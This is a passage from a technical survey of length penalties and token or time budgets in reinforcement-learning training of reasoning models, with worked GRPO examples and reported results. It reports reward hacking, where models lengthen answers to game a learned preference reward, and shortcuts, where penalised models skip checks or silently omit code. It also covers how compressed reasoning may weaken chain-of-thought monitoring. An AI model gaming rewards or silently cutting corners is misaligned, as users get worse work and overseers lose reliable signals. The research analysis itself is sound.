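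Fatemi and colleagues say the growth in response length during training is "fundamentally different from reward hacking", because it comes from the way the loss is calculated and not from a shortcut to a higher reward. Judged by rewards alone, this is correct for their four unsolved problems in either sense of the term, since longer responses earned exactly the same reward as shorter ones. Their argument doesn't extend to Countdown, where running late earned more reward because it led to more right answers.

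*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes longer responses to reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because such models tend to favour long answers. When the reward comes from checking answers, it attributes the extra length to inefficient reasoning. The paper's closing impact statement drops this distinction and describes exploiting verbosity as reward hacking in general.

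Their experiments show why the distinction is useful. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a learned preference reward and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to everyday instructions. Its average response grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Longer responses had earned more reward during training without being better by this measure, which is reward hacking in both senses. (On another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, the same model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, so not all of the training was wasted.)

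The loss of pacing in Countdown is better described as a side effect of an incomplete reward. It also counts as reward hacking in the broad sense if meeting the deadline matters more than the gain in accuracy. A better answer checker wouldn't have prevented it, because the checker was already exact. To prevent it, the designer would have had to make the reward depend on the deadline.

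## Length penalties in mathematics training

The Countdown model stopped meeting its deadline even when its reward included a small timing bonus. Rewarding brevity has worked better in mathematics training, partly because the goal is easier. Reasoning models often write far more than a mathematics problem requires, so they can cut many tokens without giving up the search that finds the answer. They also don't have to learn to follow a limit that changes from prompt to prompt.

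*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) tested a length penalty on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Prompting these models to write shorter responses had almost no effect. On MATH problems, the larger model wrote an average of 3,435 tokens when prompted to use fewer than 256, and 3,815 when prompted to use fewer than 4,096.

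### A discount on long correct answers

Their reward takes a share off each correct answer according to its length:

R = c × [1 − α σ((L − m) / s)]

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the response's length, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same problem. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

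Suppose the correct responses to a problem average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A correct response of 3,000 tokens then earns a reward of 0.946, one of 4,000 earns 0.9, and one of 5,000 earns 0.854. Regardless of length, any correct response earns more than 0.8 and any wrong one earns 0.

A fixed penalty per token would fall mainly on hard problems. Comparing each response's length with that of other responses to the same problem avoids this.

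Arora and Zanette prove that, in a simplified setting, this kind of penalty doesn't reduce accuracy. If a model can assign any probability to any complete response, and every problem has at least one correct response, the best policy always gives the shortest correct one. But a real model has to decide whether to keep thinking before it knows whether its answer is right, so it can get more reward by giving shorter responses even if it makes some extra mistakes.

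In the example, a model that is right 92% of the time at the average length earns an average reward of 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.828. If it shortened its responses by one standard deviation, each right answer would earn 0.946, so its accuracy could fall to 87.5% before its average reward fell. Because m drops by 1,000 once responses are 1,000 tokens shorter, training then favours the shorter of the new responses. The pressure towards brevity may therefore continue for as long as lengths vary, in which case the number of training steps would matter as well as α.

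### What the savings cost

The researchers trained each model for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and ran each setting three times. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0%, 1,547 | 93.2%, 4,086 | 56.3%, 12,837 |
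| α = 0 (correctness only) | 92.6%, 1,271 | 92.7%, 3,416 | 54.1%, 11,800 |
| α = 0.05 | 90.7%, 746 | 91.2%, 2,976 | 51.8%, 11,328 |
| α = 0.1 | 90.3%, 528 | 91.0%, 2,568 | 53.0%, 10,802 |
| α = 0.2 | 87.2%, 263 | 89.1%, 2,121 | 52.3%, 9,410 |
| α = 0.4 | 83.6%, 133 | 84.4%, 1,678 | 49.9%, 8,798 |

Unlike the Countdown timing bonus, even the weakest penalty had a clear effect, at least on the easier problems. At α = 0.2, the model used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 27% fewer on AIME. Arora and Zanette attribute the difference to greater waste on easy problems. The model's shortest response to a GSM8K problem was typically 44% below the average length, compared with 26% for AIME. In an extreme case, the original model took more than a page to answer 1 + 1, discussing binary arithmetic, set theory and the Peano axioms, while the version trained at α = 0.4 answered in a few lines.

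Some of the text on easy problems was useful, however. The error rate on GSM8K rose from 8.0% to 12.8% at α = 0.2, and to 16.4% at α = 0.4. On AIME, accuracy at α = 0.2 was 4 points below the original model's, but training without a penalty also lowered it by about 2 points. The remaining difference could be due to chance, since the test has only 30 problems.

An earlier version of "Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently" (Arora and Zanette) suggests that a length penalty of α = 0.4 shortened responses too quickly for the model to adapt. If so, shortening them more slowly might lose less accuracy, though the paper's experiments don't test this.

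The smaller model's results are the best evidence that a light penalty can prevent most of the growth in response length while keeping nearly all of the accuracy gained from correctness training. On GSM8K, training on correctness alone raised the model's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.9% and lengthened its responses from 705 tokens to 1,108. With α at 0.05, it reached 85.4% with 766 tokens.

The length penalty also affected performance outside mathematics, although the models were trained only on mathematics problems. On Logical Deduction, a set of ordering puzzles, the larger model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3% at α = 0.2, and its responses were about half as long. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 31.4%, though its results on this test varied widely between runs even without a penalty. Accuracy on everyday common-sense questions hardly changed for either model at that strength.

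The researchers also tried fine-tuning the original models on their own shortest correct responses. The larger model's responses to AIME problems fell to 5,806 tokens, but its accuracy also fell, to 18.3%. This may be because this fine-tuning only shows the model short correct responses, while reinforcement learning also lets the trainer discourage short attempts that fail.

### Savings that appeared without a penalty

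The run with α = 0, which rewarded only correctness, also produced shorter responses, so comparing a penalised model only with the original exaggerates the penalty's effect. On MATH500, training with α = 0.1 cut 1,518 tokens per response, but training with α = 0 cut 670.

Arora and Zanette traced this to the loss formula in their training software, which divided each response's loss by its length, as GRPO's original version does. When they removed the division and trained the larger model on correctness alone, the average change in length across the three benchmarks went from −15.2% to −0.6%. Responses still became 12% shorter on GSM8K, but 8% longer on AIME.

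On problems they usually solved, the division could push these models towards short correct answers more strongly than towards long wrong ones. This is another reason why the distilled models of Fatemi and colleagues could learn to give shorter answers without a length penalty, though their training settings were different.

### How a small penalty can take over

A penalty that looks small in the reward can still dominate training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Consider a simple reward that subtracts up to a tenth of a point for a response of 8,000 tokens:

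R = c − 0.1 × (length / 8,000)

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four right answers and four wrong ones, and in each set of four, two rollouts are 2,000 tokens long and two are 8,000. The length penalty is 0.025 for the short rollouts and 0.1 for the long ones. The mean reward is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.501, almost all of which comes from the difference between right and wrong answers.

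In another group, all eight answers are right, with the same two lengths. The mean is now 0.9375, and the standard deviation is just 0.0375 because only length still varies.

| Group | Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.975 | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| Half right | Right, 8,000 tokens | 0.900 | +0.92 | +0.53 |
| Half right | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.025 | −0.92 | −0.53 |
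| Half right | Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −0.100 | −1.07 | −0.61 |
| All right | Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.975 | +1.00 | +0.04 |
| All right | Right, 8,000 tokens | 0.900 | −1.00 | −0.04 |

In the first group, GRPO strongly encourages both kinds of correct answer, and other influences on training easily obscure the difference of 0.15 between them. In the second group, the difference is 2, and GRPO discourages a correct answer of 8,000 tokens about as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer in the first group.

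Making the penalty smaller doesn't fix this. When every answer is right, the penalty's coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels:

A_i = −(length_i − mean length) / std(length)

A penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages of +1 and −1 as a penalty of 0.1. Arora and Zanette make the same point about their own reward. If the rewards in an all-correct group are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever α is.

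The shift from rewarding correctness to rewarding brevity is also abrupt. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts are right, four with 2,000 tokens and three with 8,000, and the wrong one has 8,000. The short correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.47, the long correct ones +0.25, and the wrong one −2.63. Correctness still has the larger effect, and length becomes the deciding factor only when all eight rollouts are right. As a model improves in training, it gets every rollout right on more problems, so the length penalty can gain influence even if its coefficient stays the same.

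When every answer in a group is correct, a reward for correctness alone has no training effect. Adding a length term gives shorter answers a higher reward, so the same group now trains the model to be brief. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this signal full strength even when the length term is small.

Arora and Zanette avoid the problem by leaving out the division. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and uses the difference directly, as in the last column of the table. In both groups, the gap between short and long correct answers is then about 0.09. When they compared the two calculations with α at only 0.05, response length fell quickly during training with the division, and accuracy dropped sharply too.

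### Which answers should pay for length

The simple reward above also penalises wrong answers for their length. In a group with no right answers, GRPO would give the short failures +1 and the long ones −1. On problems the model can't yet solve, training would teach it to give shorter wrong answers, which makes it less likely to find the long solutions it needs. Over many hard problems, the model could collapse into brief guesses.

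If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, every wrong answer earns 0. A short wrong answer then can't earn more than a long one, and a group of all-wrong answers has no effect on training. As on Countdown, however, the model still has no incentive to give up on a problem it can't solve. This may partly explain why responses to AIME problems shrank less than responses to easier ones.

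Multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor has the same benefit. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li and colleagues propose GR3, which rescales rewards this way and saves over 40% of tokens. When the reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to penalising length only in correct answers, because a wrong answer's reward stays at zero. The method differs when the reward is a graded score, such as one from a learned model of human preferences. If a length penalty is subtracted from such a score, a poor response can make up for its low score by being short. Multiplying limits this because brevity then adds little to a low score.

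A more selective method penalises only the text that comes after a solution. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper published by Amazon Science, first fine-tunes models on short correct reasoning, then uses a reward that penalises tokens written after the first correct answer. Tokens before that answer aren't penalised, so the model can work on a hard problem for as long as it needs. The training program uses the right answer to apply this penalty, but the model doesn't have that answer, so some of the penalised text may be useful checking. The researchers report that their reward encourages checking only when it is necessary.

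### Comparing correct answers only with one another

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give two explanations for why length penalties reduce accuracy. They call one of them dilution. Wrong answers lower the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline, without supplying any information about length. If the penalty is γ per token, and n of G rollouts are right, the advantage of a correct response before any division is

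(1 − n/G) − γ [length − (n/G) × average correct length]

The formula should compare the response's length with the average for correct responses, but it uses only n/G of that average, where n/G is the fraction of rollouts that are correct. If half the rollouts are correct and those average 4,000 tokens, the formula compares against 2,000 tokens, so it penalizes a correct response of 4,000 tokens as if it were 2,000 tokens too long.

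This formula does less than its description suggests. The extra penalty is the same for every correct response in the group, so it doesn't change how strongly training favours short correct responses over long ones. It reduces how strongly training favours correct responses over wrong ones.

Their other explanation is that a fixed penalty may suppress reasoning that a hard problem needs and still be too weak to remove unnecessary text from an easy one.

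Their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for correctness and length:

A_i = A_i(correctness) − β × (n/G) × [ℓ_i − average ℓ of the other correct responses]

The length score ℓ is the same sigmoid that Arora and Zanette use, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers get no length term. The factor n/G makes the penalty stronger on problems that the model usually solves, as in Singh's proposed time penalty for Countdown.

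With β at 0.2, the gap between the short and long correct answers in the earlier example would be about 0.06 when half the group is right and about 0.11 when the whole group is right. Under GRPO with the simple reward, the gap rises from 0.15 to 2.

### The repaired penalty against a plain one

The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on about 2,500 competition problems. One was the distilled DeepSeek model that Arora and Zanette used, and the other was DeepScaleR, which is that model after further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the distilled model. The last column also includes MATH500 and AMC 2023.

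| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO with a plain linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

The plain penalty did the most damage on the easiest problems. It cut responses to GSM8K problems by 75%, and accuracy fell by 5 points. On AIME, it cut length by only 16%, and accuracy was slightly higher than before training. DeepScaleR's responses to GSM8K problems fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. The group calculation predicts this pattern, because easy problems are the ones that a model solves in every rollout. (None of the training problems came from GSM8K, so the models must have carried the habit over from easier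 competition problems.)

These results don't fit the concern raised in the paper that fixed penalties mainly suppress reasoning on hard problems and leave responses to easy ones too long. With the plain penalty, responses on GSM8K, a relatively easy benchmark, became far too short.

DDCA matched the accuracy of correctness-only training with 19% fewer tokens on average. Correctness-only training had lengthened responses on GSM8K, and DDCA reversed that growth. The paper's headline reduction of about 60% on GSM8K applies only to DeepScaleR; the distilled model used 28% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain on AIME is uncertain because the test has 30 problems, so DDCA's 1.5-point lead over correctness-only training amounts to less than half a problem.

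Peng and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn. Without the difficulty factor, accuracy on AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same. This suggests that easing the penalty on hard problems helps. When they compared length across the whole group instead of only among correct answers, responses on MATH500 grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. They explain that wrong answers weaken the pressure towards brevity, but their earlier analysis had said that wrong answers make the penalty too harsh. Comparing only correct answers improved efficiency in their experiments, but their proposed reason for this is doubtful.

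### When one rule for all problems does better

A length penalty that adapts to each problem doesn't always beat one that treats all problems alike. Peng and colleagues also tested TLMRE, an adaptive method, which averaged 66.8% accuracy with 6,205 tokens on the distilled model. A method with a single 4,000-token limit for every problem averaged 66.7% with 4,590. TLMRE's initials match the title of Arora and Zanette's paper, but the list of baselines credits the method to other researchers.

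Even the plain linear penalty scored better than TLMRE on the paper's combined measure of accuracy and efficiency, at 0.25 against 0.14. This measure gives a relative loss of accuracy five times the weight of a relative saving in tokens. It uses averages over the four benchmarks, which hide much of the damage on GSM8K. On DeepScaleR, TLMRE scored better, at 0.14 against 0.05 for the plain penalty.

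The comparison probably understates what the adaptive penalty can do. TLMRE's responses on the distilled model were slightly longer than those from correctness-only training, so its penalty seems to have been too weak to shorten them. In Arora and Zanette's own experiments on the same model, a light penalty roughly halved response length on MATH500 problems. A fair comparison would measure each method's accuracy after adjusting them all to use the same number of tokens.

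Neither kind of penalty lets a user choose a length in advance. Arora and Zanette note that adjusting α changes the overall amount of computation but can't set a precise number of tokens, which some applications with strict time limits need. Training that ties the reward to a budget in the prompt meets that need.

### What developers disclose

The clearest disclosure of a length penalty concerns Kimi k1.5 (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Arora and Zanette, its technical report describes a length penalty in the reward during reinforcement learning, similar in principle to theirs but not identical. They write that its strength doesn't appear to be adjustable, but Peng and colleagues cite the same report as an example of a penalty whose coefficient the developer sets in advance.

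DeepSeek's published reward for R1-Zero, in comparison, had no length term, so a developer can train a strong reasoning model without one.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper published by OpenAI, mentions length penalties as a safety concern because those that encourage compressed reasoning may make a model's reasoning text less useful for monitoring its behaviour. This shows that OpenAI's researchers regard such penalties as a realistic part of training, but the warning doesn't identify a model trained with one. Short responses from a commercial model aren't evidence of a length penalty either, since fine-tuning on short examples or the loss formula can also produce them.

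### Side effects on reasoning text

The concern about monitoring is that a model penalized for every token may leave out the parts of its reasoning that explain its answer but don't help it reach one. Experiments have given mixed results, partly because researchers measure such omissions in different ways.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning text reveals that the hint influenced it. Reasoning that reveals this is called faithful.

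Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made models less faithful on this kind of test. In 2026, another team applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and found the opposite. The more a model's responses to mathematics problems had shortened, the more often its reasoning on the hint questions was faithful.

The main difference is what the researchers counted as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The later team used another language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a cause of the answer. Reasoning that includes the professor's view and a claim of independence, but still ends with the professor's answer, passes the keyword search and fails the stricter test.

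The team also tested models that Arora and Zanette had trained. It reproduced nearly all of their results with the keyword search, but the same models became more faithful under the stricter test as the penalty increased. The two findings are compatible because penalised models mentioned the hint less often, but more often acknowledged its role when they followed it. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the results considerably, so neither figure is a stable property of a model.

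Shorter reasoning explains only part of the increase in faithfulness. The team calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its responses had been as long as the penalised model's. For the strongest penalty, the difference in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. In a separate test, penalised models were more likely to admit, when asked afterwards, that the hint had influenced them.

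*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that training with a longer context may make reasoning harder to monitor, which suggests that more reasoning text doesn't necessarily give a monitor more useful information. However, all the penalised models in these faithfulness tests were small, and the team couldn't shorten Qwen3-4B's responses below about 15% of their original length. Stronger compression might still remove information that a monitor needs.

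### Shortcuts on other tasks

The same team found that penalised models took more shortcuts. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelt word. The original model was right in 94% of attempts, usually by checking the text word by word. After training with α at 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no mistakes.

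The drop is based on about 100 attempts with each model, so it is unlikely, but possible, that it was due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training, because the other model hadn't had any reinforcement learning. The penalised model could still do the task properly, and it returned to checking word by word when prompted to work step by step.

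In a programming test, the model took a more selective shortcut. The task was to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. The most heavily penalised version often stopped early and left out later methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, the model's performance recovered completely. In the original order, the model had made the essential edit and skipped only the copying, but a user who pasted its reply over the original file would have lost working code.

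These omissions also show a limit of the faithfulness results. When the team had another language model review the programming model's reasoning, the reviewer couldn't predict from it that the programming model would leave methods out.

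## Training that pays only for answers within a stated budget

Length penalties don't teach a model to keep to a limit that changes from prompt to prompt. Singh's multiplied Countdown reward, which still gave some reward for a late correct answer, didn't either. *Engagement Process* includes an experiment with a stricter rule that gives late answers no reward. The results are the best evidence that a model can learn to be accurate without learning to ignore its budget.

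### Four budgets and an all-or-nothing reward

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 19,000 mathematics problems that another model had rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for difficulty. They gave each problem a random budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and a matching instruction. The instruction for 1,000 tokens was "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately," while the one for 8,000 told the model that it had a lot of time and should think carefully. The instructions printed in the paper contain no numbers, so the model may have had to learn from the reward how many tokens "urgent" meant.

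The experiment trained three versions with GRPO for 90 steps on about 12,000 problems, with ten rollouts per problem. The budgeted version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise, with rollouts capped at 8,000 tokens. The other two received 1 for any correct answer, one with the same cap and the other with a cap of 16,000. All three had the same instructions, so the budgeted version and the correctness-only version with the 8,000-token cap differ only in their reward.

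The test used 1,000 other problems, about 250 for each budget, and every model could write up to 32,768 tokens. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved within the budget, the share solved at any length, and the average number of tokens.

| Training | Budget 1,000 | Budget 2,000 | Budget 4,000 | Budget 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% / 40.7% / 7,554 | 4.9% / 39.8% / 6,411 | 8.2% / 34.6% / 8,718 | 22.8% / 31.1% / 8,977 |
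| Correctness only, 16,000 cap | 3.7% / 78.2% / 5,120 | 28.0% / 80.5% / 3,900 | 39.3% / 80.2% / 5,271 | 66.9% / 79.1% / 5,599 |
| Correctness only, 8,000 cap | 28.4% / 78.6% / 1,892 | 55.7% / 77.2% / 1,755 | 69.6% / 79.4% / 2,444 | 79.5% / 81.1% / 2,413 |
| Budgeted reward | 73.3% / 76.5% / 472 | 69.1% / 69.1% / 522 | 75.5% / 76.3% / 1,028 | 78.3% / 78.3% / 1,124 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, 96% of the budgeted model's right answers were within the limit, compared with 36% of the correctness-only model's. The budgeted model's raw accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower at every budget. At 8,000 tokens, the correctness-only model was slightly ahead on both measures, though each percentage for the trained models has a margin of error of about 5 points.

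The budgeted model learned to keep its responses short more than it learned to adjust their length to the budget. Its average response grew from 472 tokens to 1,124 while the budget grew eightfold, and it used only 14% of the largest budget. (The paper's discussion gives these averages as 421 and 1,409 tokens.) Longer responses also added little accuracy, so training gave the model little incentive to use more of the budget.

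Ninety steps of training nearly doubled the untrained model's surprisingly low accuracy while making its responses much shorter, so part of the gain may have come from something simpler than better mathematics, such as giving the answer in the expected format.

### Why an overrun no longer pays

According to the stopping argument, training discourages an answer at step t when the model would earn more on average by continuing. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer given after the budget earns nothing, so the expected reward for continuing past the limit is zero. The expected reward for answering at the limit is proportional to the chance of being right, which is at least zero. The stated budget therefore has the same effect on the reward as a rollout cap, even though the software lets the model keep writing.

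The earlier worked example, with a 0.1 chance of success per block and a 32-block cap, shows the size of the change. Suppose the model that recognises its own solution has used its stated budget of ten blocks without success. The table gives its average reward if it keeps searching until it succeeds or reaches the cap.

| Reward for a right answer after t blocks | Expected reward for searching on |
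|---|---|
| 1, however late | 0.90 |
| 10/t if late, as in Singh's multiplied reward | 0.56 |
| 0 if late | 0 |

Reducing the reward for late answers makes the gain from exceeding the budget smaller, but it is still much larger than the reward a model would get by guessing. The all-or-nothing rule removes that gain by giving late answers no reward.

Rewarding only correct answers within the budget also reverses the update in the hypothetical Countdown group of 16 rollouts, where rewarding correctness alone favoured late rollouts. Only the one correct, on-time rollout now gets a reward, so the advantages of the four late rollouts add up to about −1.0 and those of the twelve on-time rollouts to about +1.0.

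*Engagement Process* also includes a toy experiment that isolates this mechanism. A simple learning program had to complete a task by a deadline and could choose among five ways of thinking, the slower ones being more accurate. When thinking took no time in training, the program chose the slowest way in 94% of cases, then missed 79% of its deadlines in a test where thinking did take time. When thinking took time in training, the program chose the slowest way in 21% of cases, missed no deadlines and succeeded almost three times as often as the first program.

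### Problems that the model can't solve in time

Like Singh's multiplied reward, the all-or-nothing rule gives a model that hasn't found a solution a reason to stop only if a guess might be right. A guess might be right on some mathematics problems, but a Countdown model trained with this reward might still exceed the budget on puzzles it can't solve.

Penalising every overrun would fix this, but *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that it would also reward giving up early on unsolved questions. The researchers, who train a separate program to guide a model's reasoning within a budget, therefore also penalise wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. The all-or-nothing rule avoids this problem because giving up early earns no reward.

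The model can learn from this rule only if some rollouts succeed within the budget. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved none of its 243 test problems within 1,000 tokens, so at first nearly every group with that budget must have scored all zeros, which gave the model nothing to learn from. It sometimes succeeded with larger budgets, and training on those presumably made its responses shorter in general, until some also fit within 1,000 tokens. If every problem had been given the smallest budget, the model might not have learned at all.

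*The Halt Vector* (2026) examines the same difficulty using 3,000 problems and eight saved attempts at each. The researchers estimate that a single limit for all problems would leave about 52% of them without a useful training signal, because right answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. Basing each problem's limit on its own right answers would reduce that share to about 1%. In actual training, though, these limits shortened responses by at most 4.5%, less than the 5.9% from a plain length penalty.

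### What the result implies for Countdown

In both experiments, the software didn't enforce the limit given to the model, and correctness training led to frequent overruns. But the all-or-nothing rule isn't the only difference between the budgeted mathematics model and the Countdown models that stopped pacing themselves.

The difference between the tasks probably matters most. The budgeted mathematics model was right 76.5% of the time using fewer than 500 tokens on average, so it lost little accuracy by stopping early. By the earlier rough estimate, the Countdown model could solve only about 23% of its puzzles within the deadlines. An all-or-nothing reward could train a Countdown model to answer within the budget, but it couldn't recover solutions that take longer than that to find.

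The models also behaved differently before training. Singh's model already kept roughly to its deadline, and he trained only a small set of added weights. Qwen3-8B hardly responded to its budget, and the researchers updated all its weights. Their experiment therefore shows that a reward can teach a model to keep to a budget, which is in one way a stronger result, but it doesn't test whether the reward would preserve that behavior in a model that already had it.

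The difference in units is smaller, because Singh's simulated seconds were converted from tokens at a nearly fixed rate. His model received regular messages about the time left, while the mathematics model had only the instruction at the start, so the Countdown deadline should have been easier to keep.

The results show that reinforcement learning for accuracy doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to pace itself. They don't show that, on a task that needs long search, a model can be as accurate under a tight limit as without one.

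### A clock that runs while the model waits

Tokens are a poor measure of time when a model uses tools such as a web search or a program, because the model also has to wait for the tools and can't control how long they take. *Timely Machine* (Ma et al.) defines a model's budget in seconds, which include both writing and waiting.

Timely-Eval tests models on text adventure games, machine-learning tasks and ordinary reasoning questions. In the games, researchers could choose how long each action took. When actions were instant, smaller models sometimes won because they wrote faster and took more turns. In a game called *Detective*, with 50 to 120 seconds to play, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion. When each action took about 50 seconds, every model got a similar number of turns and the largest one played best.

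More time raised scores in the games but made little difference on the machine-learning tasks, where the first few versions of the code usually determined the result. Rewarding only correctness would therefore create a stronger incentive to use more time in the games.

For the reasoning questions, the researchers timed each model on each problem without a limit, then set limits from 0.75 to 3 times that duration. A late answer counted as wrong. Some models seldom called the timer. Under the tightest limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used it on 40% of AIME problems and 8% of MATH problems, and Qwen3-14B on 10% and 6%. Some late answers may have come more from not checking the timer than from ignoring it.

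### Training with the timer

Ma and colleagues' training method, Timely-RL, starts with supervised examples. A larger Qwen3 model produced a million solutions to reasoning problems while using the timer under various limits, and they trained Qwen3-8B on these and on examples from the other tasks. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they multiplied the timer's readings by varying factors and added noise so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed writing speed.

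For a reasoning question with time limit T, the reward for an answer at time t is

- 0 if the answer is late
- 0.1 if it is on time but wrong
- 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(πt/2T) if it is on time and right

The 0.1 gives the model a reason to answer by the deadline even when it has no solution, which a purely all-or-nothing reward does not. The last term increases the reward as the model uses more of the time, so a correct answer gets 0.88 halfway through the budget and 1.0 at the deadline. A model that has finished early can therefore raise its reward by waiting. Ma and colleagues found that reasoning length rose clearly with the budget after this training, but because the reward encourages longer responses, this doesn't by itself show that the extra thinking was useful.

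The table shows the share of problems that each version finished within 75% of the usual time. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Supervised examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then correctness only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

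The supervised examples account for most of the improvement. Timely-RL added 4 to 7 points on two of the tests and nothing on MATH, while training on correctness lowered the on-time rate on all three. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B, the fully trained model also solved more problems within the limit, 36% against 20% on GPQA Diamond and 52% against 42% on MATH. Even so, it was late on almost half of the problems. (An untrained model can meet a limit by luck, because its second attempt at a problem may simply be shorter than the one that set the limit.)

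The shape of the time bonus mattered too. When the researchers replaced the sine curve with a bonus that rose in a straight line, the on-time rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% on AIME but rose from 56% to 60% on MATH. They attribute the drop to the straight line giving too little incentive to use the time. Judging by the formulas, the reason may instead be that the straight line encourages the model to finish too close to the deadline. Its bonus keeps rising with each extra second until the deadline, whereas the sine curve has almost levelled off by then.

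The trained model also did well in the games, but the four games in the test were among the sixteen it trained on.

### Asking for a number of tokens

An earlier method trains a model to produce a requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the instruction "Think for N tokens" to mathematics problems, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained DeepScaleR with GRPO for 700 steps on the reward

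R = c − 0.0003 × |N − length|

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so an overrun of that size pays only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 30 percentage points. Under Singh's two smaller Countdown bonuses, lateness could never cost more than 0.15 in total. The penalty here also applies to wrong answers, so it teaches the model to stop at the target even on problems it can't solve.

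For users who want a maximum instead of an exact length, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps with a different reward:

R = c × clip[α(N − length) + 0.5, 0, 1]

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less, down to zero. They argue that GRPO needs this gradual limit to learn, but it needs only some difference in reward within a group, and the all-or-nothing rule in *Engagement Process* supplied enough. A gradual limit is probably more useful when almost every rollout starts out too long.

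The exact-length model's average response was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics tests, and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. This measure compares the average length with the target, so responses that are too long offset those that are too short. If half of the responses had 500 tokens and half had 1,500, the measured error for a 1,000-token request would be zero. The researchers' plots of individual responses, however, show lengths clustered near the targets.

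Length control reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. The exact-length model scored about 1 point below the same base model trained with a 4,000-token cap but no length target, and the maximum-length model matched that baseline. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both length-controlled models scored 20 to 25 points higher than the S1 method, which uses software to cut off the reasoning or prolong it by inserting "Wait". S1 often interrupts a long solution, which a trained model can avoid by planning a shorter one.

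### What developers offer instead

Most commercial developers now let users choose a level of effort, such as low, medium or high, instead of a number of tokens. *E1* argues that users can't choose a sensible number of tokens without knowing how hard the problem is, whereas a relative setting can allow more thinking on harder problems. *E1* uses reinforcement learning to train a model to follow such a setting.

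More effort usually helps, but not always. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on large data-analysis tasks, reports mean scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 33.3 at low effort, 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at extra-high. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low to 26.9 at medium, then slipped to 26.2 at high. Effort labels also differ between developers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, treats medium effort as high.

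An effort level sets no amount of thinking that the model could exceed, so it isn't a budget. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) asked models to pick their own level and described low only as the fastest and cheapest option, with the least thinking.

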